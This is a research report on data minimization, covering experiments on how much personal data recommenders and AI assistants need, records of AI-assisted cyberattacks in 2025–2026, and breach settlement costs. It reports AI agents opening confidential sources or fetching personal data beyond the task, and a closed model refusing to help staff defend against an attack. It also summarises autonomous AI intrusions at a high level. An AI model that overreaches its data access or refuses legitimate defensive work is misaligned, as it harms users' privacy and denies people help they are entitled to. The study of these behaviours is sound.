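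Fifteen random ratings per person were nearly enough to predict how people would rate films, though this meant withholding 79% of the available data on them. With a method that describes each person and film by 30 numbers, the typical error rose only from 0.818 to 0.828 stars. With one that finds people of similar taste, it rose from 0.915 to 0.963. The choice of ratings mattered a great deal. When the 30-number method was given the ratings of each person's 15 favorite films, its error was 0.999, worse than the 0.876 it reached with a single random rating per person.

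These small losses make minimization look somewhat better than it is. Three values (3, 3.5 and 4 stars) made up 61% of the ratings, so even a crude guess is close. The system had also learned from the complete ratings of the other 70% of users, which suggests that a firm can trim many histories but not that it can trim all of them. Some users lost much more than the average, and Biega and colleagues could not predict well which ones. For the similar-taste method, traits such as the number of ratings or the variety of genres explained at most about a tenth of the differences between users.

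In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021) asked when a firm should stop collecting data. Their method gathers data in small batches, and after each one it retrains the system and fits a curve of error against the amount of data. It stops once the curve is flatter than a slope the firm has chosen. The curve has three pieces because error falls at different rates early, midway and late in collection.

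The method was tested on ratings of businesses by 1,500 Google users and stopped collecting after 41% of the available data. The right stopping point, calculated with all the results available, was 42%. The usual single curve would have continued to 62% because it overestimated the benefit of more data. A firm that relies on such a forecast will collect too much, even though it thinks it has checked how much it needs. The researchers also tried requesting only the ratings that the system was least sure about, which reduced the total, but most of the requests went to a small group of people.

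More recent work gives a less comfortable picture. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, looked for the smallest history that would preserve the quality of each person's recommendations. One of their methods starts with the full history and repeatedly removes whichever item matters least. They tested two recommendation models on large datasets of films and songs:

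| Model | Share of history needed for 98% of the original quality | Share needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN (simpler) | 15.5% to 49.1% | 88.2% to nearly all |
| EASE (more accurate) | 49.3% to 67.3% | 97.8% to 98.7% |

What counts as necessary data depends on whether the firm accepts a 2% loss, and the GDPR doesn't mention any such figure. The better model also needed more data, so a firm that improves its software may have to keep longer histories. The search takes a lot of computation, about 6,000 model runs per person with EASE on Netflix ratings, and it must start from the full history. Leysen and colleagues found that long histories shrink most, which suits a firm whose oldest customers have the longest histories.

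None of these experiments measured sales, so they don't show how much a 1% rise in prediction error would cost a shop. It might cost nothing, or more than the theft of the deleted ratings would have.

### Whether smaller datasets leak less

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested what a firm and a thief each lose when the firm shrinks its data. One dataset described 11,162 customers in a bank's telephone marketing campaign, and another held 1,797 images of handwritten digits. Their software could blank out any single entry, such as one customer's age, while leaving other customers' ages in place. Cutting the bank's entries to 18.75% of the original number made a model trained on them 2% less accurate, and cutting them to 6.25% made it 5% less accurate.

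The researchers then tested two attacks that a thief could make on the reduced dataset. One tried to match people to their rows, and the other tried to infer the missing values. Matching still worked almost perfectly on the digits after most methods had cut the data to about a fifth, because each image has so many details that a few are enough to identify it. Inferring the missing values also worked to a significant extent on both datasets, because the remaining values are correlated with the missing ones.

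Removing whole rows lowered the matching risk in step with the size of the dataset, while removing whole columns barely lowered it. For the retailer, this favors deleting dormant customers' records over dropping a few fields from everyone's. Choosing which fields to drop can also reduce the risk. When Ganesh and colleagues set the software to prioritize removing entries that single people out, the matching risk on the digits data fell by more than half with no further loss of accuracy.

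The matching test is harsh, however, because the attacker already held every complete original and so would learn little from a match. A real thief usually knows less about the victims and may have wanted a column that the firm has dropped, such as Social Security numbers.

Five runs of the same minimizing software on the bank data also kept very different entries, and any two runs had at most about a quarter of their entries in common. Many different small datasets can serve the same purpose, so a firm cannot easily show that any particular entry was necessary.

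### What AI assistants and agents need

People tell AI assistants far more than they tell a film site. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how much of that detail the assistant needs, using 533 prompts from real chats and from medical and legal exams. Their software could keep each detail, delete it, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York. It started with the most heavily censored version of each prompt and restored details until the answer was as good as the answer to the original prompt.

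On the chat prompts, GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the personal details intact; the software deleted 85.7% and blurred the rest. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% intact. Stronger models therefore make it easier to send less personal data. Small models need more of it, but they fit on a phone, so the data can stay there. Two other AI models, working from the surrounding text, correctly guessed no more than 7.7% of the deleted details on any dataset.

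Finding the minimum is harder in practice. The software judged each censored prompt by comparing the model's answer with its answer to the full prompt, so the model had already received the full prompt. When Zhou and colleagues instead asked models to decide in advance what to remove, the models mostly left in more than necessary, often blurring details they could have deleted.

An assistant that remembers past conversations can also work from much less than the whole record. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) had two models answer 180 four-option questions by choosing the reply that best suited a fictional user. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 54.4% of the time with either the full history or only the 5% of it most similar to the question. GPT-5.6-terra was right 43.3% of the time with the full history and 40.6% with the 5%. Given only the relevant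 remark, about 1% of the text, each model scored 15.6 percentage points higher than with the full history.

Shortening the history reduces what the model reads but not what the firm stores, because nobody knows which 5% will matter until the user asks. It can even undo a deletion. Some of the fictional users had asked the assistant to forget a preference, and the shortened text could keep the preference but omit the request. Hayashi and Shin conclude that firms must apply such requests to the stored history.

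A longer memory does not always help the user. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), assistants with stored facts about a user noticed fewer of the important things they had not been told than assistants without memory did. They also made up information more often, in 3.7% to 11.7% of cases compared with 1%.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, raise a different problem because they choose which records to open. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 office and customer-service tasks with invented records. Every task could be done without extra personal data, but the agents fetched some in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the agent. Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, since it had the second-highest completion rate but fetched extra data in 21% of cases. All ten models are older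 than today's best, so rates for current models may differ.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents open a confidential source when less intrusive ones offer the same information. For example, an agent booking a taxi from an airport could learn the terminal by asking the user, checking a public flight page, or opening the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. Across 55 tasks, five models opened the confidential source in 30% of runs, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. An instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% rate by only about one percentage point. Labeling each source with its level of intrusiveness lowered the rate by 7 points, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it by 15.

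Agents also pass on more data than they need to. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks for the weather near their cancer hospital. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and address instead of just the city. In 20 everyday tasks, three models from 2024 included unnecessary personal data in 81% to 88% of their calls to other software. Privacy instructions lowered this to between 36% and 76%. A filter that rewrote each call before it was sent cut a weighted measure of exposure by 81% to 92%, and the rewritten calls remained valid.

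Evidence is mixed on how well instructions limit agents' use of data. *AgentDAM* (2025) found that a privacy-minded prompt with step-by-step reasoning considerably reduced what web agents disclosed, with little effect on their work. Zhang and colleagues instead measured what agents opened, and found that prompts prevented only a small part of it. What an agent opens matters more for theft, because each unnecessary fetch can leave another copy of the data in the agent's working memory or logs.

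Technically enforced access limits are more reliable than instructions. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes the sources an agent has permission to use from those it can technically reach. If a web form requires information that the permitted sources lack, an agent trying to complete the form may look in the others. A firm that trims an agent's inputs but leaves the rest of its files within reach could increase its exposure. An intruder who takes over such an agent has the equivalent of a valid login to all those files.

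Setting a limit on the data an agent sees requires knowing in advance what the task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem when people describe tasks in everyday language. *Minim* (2026) proposes a local filter that scores every item on a web page for sensitivity and necessity before the agent sees it.

### Whether AI makes deletion cheaper

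Carlini and colleagues searched old email and scanned files to show what a thief could do. The costs of these searches also indicate what a firm would pay to find the same data first. The password search cost at most 20 cents per thousand emails.

At that rate, if the retailer has 20 emails from each of its two million old customers, searching all 40 million would cost up to $8,000. That looks cheap next to the $160,000 a year that the old customers' database records alone are expected to cost the retailer. But a search for every kind of personal secret would cost $400,000, assuming a price of $5,000 per half million emails, and would be worthwhile only if prices have fallen far enough since early 2025.

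Faster tools miss many identifiers. The rule-based detector in Li and Xu's filter adds less than two milliseconds to a typical call, but it found only 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and Social Security numbers. Adding software trained to recognize names raised that to 74%, with a delay of 26 milliseconds. A firm that deleted everything the combined detector flagged would still unknowingly keep about a quarter of the identifiers.

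After finding data, someone also has to establish whose they are, whether the firm still needs them or must keep them by law, and where the other copies went. Mistakes do more harm here than in a thief's search, because a thief can ignore a false match. If 5% of what the software flags is wrong and the firm deletes it all automatically, one deletion in twenty destroys the wrong data. None of these experiments measured the cost of the whole process, from search to confirmed erasure.

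A fixed expiry date avoids most of the work of deciding which data to keep. A firm that deletes every email after three years needs no classifier and no judgment about individual messages, but it also loses the useful ones.

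## Records of AI-assisted attacks and what was taken

In the worked example, the retailer deletes its dormant records only if p, the yearly chance of theft, rises from 2% to more than 6.25%. There is no public count of data thefts across all firms, so the nearest substitutes are published reports, insurance claims, security companies' caseloads and laboratory tests.

### Published reports

The security writer Daniel Miessler maintains *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks. On November 17, 2026, it listed 289 operations since January 2023 in which an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press had stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

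| Year | Reported operations | Operations in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the remaining cases AI only helped a person, for example by writing a message or faking a voice. Miessler grades each entry by its evidence. About half (146) are "confirmed", meaning the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator said, with evidence such as recovered prompts, that the attackers used AI. Another 110 are "strong", meaning a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code style. The other 33 are "suspected".

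At the 2026 pace, the list will grow by about 200 entries this year, two and a half times as many as in 2025. This growth is a poor measure of p. Miessler warns that the list includes only what people noticed and wrote up, and 201 of the 289 entries rest on a single independent publisher. Investigators also look for AI more often than they did in 2023. The list can also undercount, because one entry can cover many victims and an attacker who used AI without leaving traces doesn't appear at all.

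The change in what AI does is harder to explain by publicity alone. Miessler also tracks 154 free software kits that let AI models carry out attacks, and reports in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that 14 had turned up in real attacks by 26 groups and that investigators had tied seven of the kits to confirmed breaches.

### What an attack costs and what AI can do

The best public figure for the cost of AI-assisted attacks comes from a campaign that began on September 25, 2026. One hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and left them running for several weeks. They broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use AI models, or about $4 per target and $50 per successful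 breach. IBTimes UK, in *It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff* (2026), described the hacker as Chinese-speaking.

At $50 per breach, small databases become worth stealing, since a criminal who could sell customer records for one cent each would cover that cost with 5,000 of them. This supports the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that obscure targets would lose their protection. But the $50 excludes the hacker's own time and the work of turning stolen data into money, and breaking into a company's website doesn't necessarily give access to its customer files.

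Laboratory tests show that AI can also handle longer attacks. In a summary of its latest annual security report, Microsoft (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both older than today's best models, each completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, independently found that GPT-5.5 could finish its simulated attack on a corporate network, the second model to do so. The institute estimates that this task would take a person about 20 hours.

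Nobody was defending the network in Microsoft's test, so the result shows what AI can do against a company that isn't watching. Microsoft also estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months at this kind of work. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and no company can ban a criminal from using it after that. The closed models passed these tests between April and June 2026, so by that estimate open-weight models would pass them around the end of the year.

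In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified a year of real attacks involving the company's models. They worked from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). AI let less skilled people do advanced work, and Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication had become a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker was. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and there is no comparison group of attackers who didn't use AI.

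Attackers are also getting faster. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others on the same network, a measure called "breakout time", according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited in the OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026). CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by criminals and spies who use AI. That increase includes both new attacks and existing attackers who have adopted AI, and CrowdStrike sells protection against both. Faster intrusions strengthen the case for deleting data, because a thief who needs half an hour may finish before anyone responds.

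Microsoft has a similar commercial interest, and it sees mainly what happens to users of its own products. Those products produce more than 165 trillion security signals a day, according to Microsoft's overview of the report (2026). Despite its commercial interest, Microsoft concluded that attacks run by AI remained few in the year to June 2026 and that people still meaningfully directed most complex intrusions.

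### Insurance claims up to 2025

Insurance claims are a better measure of how often attacks happen than published reports because an insurer knows how many firms it covers. Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition writes in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that the overall frequency of claims stayed relatively stable from 2022 through 2025 (Woods, 2026). Miessler's yearly count, however, rose from 5 in 2023 to 80 in 2025. Most likely, many criminals used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and investigators got better at noticing when AI was used.

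Claims data have their own gaps. Insurers choose which firms to cover and can require them to improve their defenses, so Coalition's customers may be safer than average. Firms also don't claim for thefts they never discover.

The exception in Coalition's data is business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into an employee's inbox. These claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that automation contributed, since AI can write deceptive messages, steal passwords and search inboxes that criminals once had to read themselves.

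These claims usually concern stolen money, but anyone who logs in to an employee's inbox can also read the customers' letters and attachments stored there. If the employee has kept ten years of email, deleting messages older than three years would remove most of it, though a criminal could still use last week's invoice to arrange a false payment.

### October 2026

Attacks began rising much faster in the autumn of 2026, during what security professionals call "Black October". Researchers using AI found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, that were about ten years old. On October 21, several European governments took websites offline as a precaution. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attacks through the flaws by that day, but five days later it confirmed that attackers were using them and gave federal agencies until October 29 to fix their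 systems, as Lake (2026) recounts in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*.

The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said the company detected thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. It detected tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards, and soon millions, according to Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Most of these attempts may have failed, but they show how little time a firm has to install a fix once its existence is public.

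On October 29, thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On the same day Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps firms recover from attacks, turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies about the month, and Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the results. Eleven gave a comparison for the attacks they handled:

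| Company | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

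The median rise is about two-thirds. Requests for help rose faster. The cloud security company Wiz received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and GuidePoint Security's regular customers made five times as many calls. Request counts exaggerate the rise when companies are full, because a victim that three companies turn away before a fourth takes the case appears in all four companies' records. Counts of completed cases then understate the rise, because a company with no free staff can't take on more work however many firms are under attack.

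Rapid7 said its severe incidents stayed level while minor intrusions increased. Its vice president Christiaan Beek doubted that attackers using AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so its average case took more work.

Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). That is a ratio of 2.2, but with counts this small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.1 even if every incident were independent. The actual range is wider because the PHP flaws exposed many firms in the same week. The number of clients may also have changed between May and October, and an incident report doesn't mean that the client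 lost data or money.

It is uncertain how much of the rise AI caused. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI. EconoTimes, in *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026), concluded that the companies' accounts did not establish AI as the cause. It also reported one of the few official counts, from Switzerland, which had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. In November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said that the attackers used AI, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*.

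A firm deciding what to delete needs to know the level of p more than why it rose. The cause matters mainly for predicting whether the rise will last. If the October figures came mostly from two flaws in PHP, they should fall as firms install the fix. But Microsoft expects the number of known, unfixed software flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls. Its *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) says that researchers and companies published nearly 40,000 flaws in the first half of 2026.

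### What the attackers took

The harm that deletion could have prevented varies widely among victims. Firms seldom publish the age of stolen records, so the dormant share usually has to be guessed from the type of organization.

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of two AI models. Check Point Research found in *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) that the breach affected tax records, civil registry data, vehicle records and patient files. Much of this data must have been old, because a civil registry keeps birth and marriage records for a lifetime. Keeping such records is the agencies' job, so they couldn't simply have deleted them, but they could have moved older files offline, as Schneier suggested for the US personnel agency. The attacker also used one of the models to analyze the stolen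 data and plan further steps, so a forgotten file could have aided the intrusion as well as harming the people named in it.

In 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to extort seventeen organizations, ranging from healthcare providers to emergency services. The criminal stole sensitive data instead of locking the victims' computers, and wrote a tailored ransom note for each, according to Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*. The criminal's leverage was the threat to publish the data, so each record a victim had already deleted would have weakened it. A hospital that must by law keep patient files for years could have deleted less than a retailer, but even a hospital can discard old job applications and duplicate files.

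**GMO Internet.** Attackers breached this Japanese company in autumn 2026, reportedly misusing an AI security-testing tool. They demanded $50 million, and customers found unauthorized transactions. Casovan mentions the company's need to compensate customers but doesn't say how many records were stolen. Deleting the details of people who closed their accounts years ago would have protected those people from exposure, but it would not have stopped the transactions, which require working accounts.

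The University of New Mexico Hospital canceled all appointments and surgeries after an attack in October. University Hospitals in Cleveland rescheduled procedures, and its patients lost access to their online records. The known harm at both hospital systems came from the interruption, which storing fewer records would not have prevented. If the attackers also copied patient files, keeping fewer old files would have reduced what they could take.

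In October, an attacker broke into the accounts of 1.4% of users of the coding service OpenCode and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. If any of those accounts were unused, closing them earlier would have protected their owners, and a spending limit would have limited the losses of every affected user.

AI services have also created a new kind of archive, the chat history, which often contains program code and passwords. According to Microsoft, malicious browser add-ons that collected people's chats with AI assistants were installed nearly 900,000 times and reached more than 20,000 organizations. Regularly deleting old conversations would have left less to steal, though the add-ons could still have read new ones.

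### How many incidents involve stolen data

The clearest figure comes from Microsoft's announcement of its 2025 report (2026), which states that 80% of the incidents its security teams investigated between July 2024 and June 2025 involved data theft or leakage. In *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, Strazdina, a Microsoft executive, describes the same 80% as incidents in which attackers "aimed to steal data". The difference matters because a failed attempt does not harm the people in the database. If a quarter of those attackers took nothing, the share of incidents with a theft would be 60%.

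That gives a range of 60% to 80% for intrusions serious enough to call in investigators. Attacks in which criminals used AI include far more fraud. Of the 32 entries in Miessler's list for 2023 and 2024, 15 involve a faked voice or face, usually to trick someone into paying. Coalition handled a similar claim in 2026, which involved no customer database. An employee sent $190,000 to a Hong Kong bank account after a video call with a fake chief executive.

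The growing share of attacks that AI partly runs suggests that the mix has since shifted toward intrusion. If intrusions now make up half to two-thirds of AI-assisted incidents, and 60% to 80% of intrusions involve data theft, then data were stolen in 30% to 53% of AI-assisted incidents. This estimate is rough because both inputs are uncertain, and it covers every kind of data. In one attack that Microsoft describes, malware took about 2,000 passwords and other secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims, and deleting former customers' records would have done little to reduce that loss.

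Theft may be growing more slowly than intrusion as a whole. CrowdStrike found that criminals named 455 law firms and other legal organizations on websites where they publish stolen material, 39% more than the year before. This count is too low because victims that pay quickly may never be listed, but the yearly change is still informative if victims pay about as often as before. Old data is also a risk at law firms, which keep files on closed cases. Details of a divorce or failed merger can still embarrass a former client long after the firm has stopped earning anything from the case.

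### Publicity and defense

Press coverage can make a wave of attacks look larger than it was. Kobie's article opens with the claim that data breaches doubled in a year, but the Reuters survey behind it found increases mostly between 30% and 100%, and counted incidents of all kinds. Some incidents reported in October weren't attacks. Anthropic first said that one of its models had gotten around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia, but later confirmed that the model had used the state's public data site. Lake notes that human error caused other incidents that month.

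Early AI-run attacks were also clumsier than the headlines suggested. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. An analyst at the security company Expel pointed out that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address in the ransom demand, which would have left the attacker unable to collect, as Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

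Defenders also use AI, sometimes the same models as attackers. When an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company's staff first asked a closed model for help. The model refused because of its safety rules, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help fend off the attack. Microsoft says that its own AI defenses helped cut response times from hours to seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. Microsoft is describing a product it sells, but a response in seconds would be much faster than a thief who needs 29 minutes.

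Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can repair them in time. The PHP researchers used AI to find weaknesses that had gone unnoticed for about ten years, which makes websites safer in the long run. But in the short run, publishing a repair shows attackers where the weakness was, and AI helps them use the repair to work out an attack. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defense has not sped up. Yang thinks this could be temporary, because AI might eventually install repairs automatically without interrupting the website.

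### How far p has risen

Coalition's stable claims suggest little or no rise in p for the average insured firm through 2025. The rise in 2026 depends on how long the October conditions last. If the median rise of two-thirds lasts only three months and the other nine months look like 2025, the yearly total goes up by about 17%. If Marsh's ratio of 2.2 holds for the whole year, the total more than doubles. A defensible range for the increase in p is therefore a factor of about 1.2 to 2.2, if the share of attacks involving theft stays the same. The 39% rise in law firms listed on criminals' websites falls within that range.

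The true figure could lie outside the range. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, which is consistent with no rise in the thefts that matter most, while Sygnia's caseload tripled. The range is also an average over firms that mostly have insurance or can afford outside investigators. Small companies that criminals used to ignore may have seen a larger rise, and they are less likely to appear in anyone's figures.

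In Bono's formula, which compares attackers' AI with defenders', this range means attackers have gained 1.2 to 2.3 times as much as defenders.

For the retailer, p rises from 2% to between 2.4% and 4.4%, and the expected cost of each record rises from $0.08 a year to between $0.10 and $0.18. The dormant records, worth $0.25, are still worth keeping. The retention period is more sensitive to p. In the earlier example of a record that loses half its value each year, the retailer should cut the period from four years to three once p passes about 3.1%.

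If a larger database attracts more thieves, as in the model by Fainmesser and colleagues, the retailer should start deleting dormant records when p reaches about 3.1% instead of 6.25%. The $50 campaign, which swept through 1,200 websites, looks more like the kind of attack in which database size doesn't affect who is targeted.

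## Court cases and settlements after breaches

The keep-or-delete rule also depends on c, the loss per stolen record, which was $4 in the worked example. In the United States, much of that loss comes from class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone whose data was stolen. These cases nearly always end in dismissal or settlement, so they are better evidence of what firms pay than of what counts as negligence.

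### How an American class action runs

A case usually begins with a letter telling people that their data was stolen. Every US state requires companies to notify residents of certain thefts of their personal data, and law firms look for clients among the recipients. Several law firms often file suits over the same breach, and a judge combines them.

In October 2023, intruders entered the network of the cable company Comcast through a flaw in remote-access equipment from the software company Citrix, which had already released a fix. Comcast told customers two months later. *Judge Approves $117.5 Million Settlement in 'Complex' Comcast Data Breach Case* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the customers made 23 legal claims, including one under a federal cable law that nobody had previously used for a breach.

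A defendant normally asks the judge to dismiss the case early, arguing that the plaintiffs suffered no injury or that it owed them no duty of care. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and hire experts. The judge then decides whether the victims' claims are similar enough to try together, a step called class certification. Certification can be difficult when one victim has lost $3,000 to fraud and another has lost nothing. Both sides have reason to settle before that decision, because certification can turn one person's small claim into a claim for millions of people, and refusal usually ends the case.

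Comcast settled for $117.5 million after five mediation sessions. The judge gave preliminary approval in January 2026 and final approval in August. By then the court had not decided whether the last four digits of a Social Security number are sensitive, whether Comcast had scrambled its passwords too weakly, or whether the customers' data had reached the dark web, where criminals trade stolen files. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

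A California judge withheld preliminary approval from a $2.3 million settlement over an attack on a credit union because the lawyers had filed "boilerplate language", according to Law360's *OE Fed Credit Union's $2.3M 'Boilerplate' Breach Deal Denied*.

Few breach victims claim their settlement money. In the Comcast settlement, customers can claim up to $10,000 for documented losses and lost time, or take $50 instead. After the lawyers' 27% fee, about $86 million remains, enough to pay $50 to 1.7 million people, or roughly 5% of the 31.7 million in the class. The arrangement works only because the lawyers expect most people not to file a claim.

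### Standing

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Most data theft victims cannot show a loss when they sue, and some never suffer one.

The Supreme Court has tightened the requirement in three cases, none of them about a breach. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government was intercepting their calls. The court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. Defendants have cited the second point against victims who paid for credit monitoring. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a search site had published false details about a man's job and family. The court held that a plaintiff must show a concrete harm even when the defendant has broken a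 law.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) has had the largest effect on breach cases. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The court let only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses claim damages, because the false alerts about the other 6,332 had never left its files. People at risk of future harm can seek a court order to prevent it, but they can't claim damages for the risk alone. According to Lawfare, an intangible harm counts only if it has a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognized, such as the disclosure of private facts.

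Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs* predicted that people whose data thieves had accessed but not misused would probably lose in federal court. The regional appeals courts have since disagreed about that:

- The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had already held in *Tsao v. Captiva* that a mere risk of identity theft is too little. In 2023 it accepted that finding one's card details for sale on the dark web is enough.
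- The Third Circuit found a concrete injury in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), in which a ransomware gang had published employees' records. Morrison Foerster's *No Injury, No Data Breach Claims?* notes that the court weighed three factors, which were whether the attack was deliberate, whether anyone had misused the data and how sensitive they were.
- The Second Circuit, which covers New York, went further in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023). It treated exposure of a Social Security number to a thief as an injury in itself, similar to the disclosure of private facts.
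- The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbors, requires public dissemination. In a case about the car insurer Elephant, it let two people sue because their driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web, but not others who only feared misuse.

In the Elephant case, the types of data stolen also limited what plaintiffs could claim. One plaintiff complained of extra spam calls, but the court rejected this because nobody had alleged that the thieves obtained phone numbers, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Ransomware Reality Check*. A firm that never collects phone numbers can make the same argument against such a complaint.

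In March 2026 the insurer Elephant asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement over standing in data breach cases, arguing that lower courts "have yet to settle on a consistent standard" (Mealey's, *Insurer Urges High Court To Resolve Circuit Split Over Data Breach Standing*, 2026). Elephant then settled with the plaintiffs, and the court dismissed the request in May (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision*, 2026). Meal argues in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* that appeals courts keep misapplying *TransUnion* to cyberattacks. Settlements like Elephant's make it harder to find a case in which the Supreme Court could correct them.

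Standing can also shrink a class at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that class members who aren't named in the suit must produce evidence of standing to survive that stage, according to Husch Blackwell's *Ninth Circuit Looks to TransUnion v. Ramirez in FCRA Case* (2026). The case was about the Fair Credit Reporting Act, not a breach. If judges apply the ruling to breaches, a class of 30 million might shrink to the people who can show that someone misused or published their data.

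A plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court can often sue in state court, where the federal requirement doesn't apply. In Rhode Island, a state judge approved a $2.9 million settlement over a 2024 ransomware attack on a health care provider, as Mealey's reported in *$2.9M Data Breach Class Action Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The lawyers received nearly $1 million of it.

### What settlements cost per person

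The largest settlements come to a few dollars for each person whose data was exposed. Each figure in the table is the total a firm agreed to pay, including lawyers' fees, divided by the number of people affected. It excludes regulators' penalties for the same breaches.

| Company and year of breach or disclosure | People affected | Settlement | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | Up to $425 million | 2.89 |
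| AT&T, call records, 2024 | About 110 million | $28 million | 0.25 |
| Capital One, 2019 | 98 million | $190 million | 1.94 |
| Anthem, 2015 | 78 million | $115 million | 1.47 |
| T-Mobile, 2021 | 76.6 million | $350 million | 4.57 |
| AT&T, account details, 2024 | 73 million | $149 million | 2.04 |
| Conduent, 2024–2025 | 62 million | $80 million (proposed) | 1.29 |
| Comcast, 2023 | 31.7 million | $117.5 million | 3.71 |
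| Norton Healthcare, 2023 | 2.5 million | $11 million | 4.40 |
| DaVita, 2025 | 2.4 million | Up to $15 million (proposed) | 6.25 |

The median is about $2.50 a person, but two of the settlements could still change. *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* (Levine, 2026) reports that a judge asked for more information about the settlement with Conduent, which processes payments and records for other organizations. The dialysis provider DaVita's settlement had only preliminary approval in August 2026, according to Paubox's *DaVita agrees to $15M ransomware settlement*, and $5 million of its $15 million depends on supplemental payments. Without that $5 million, DaVita's cost falls to $4.17 a person.

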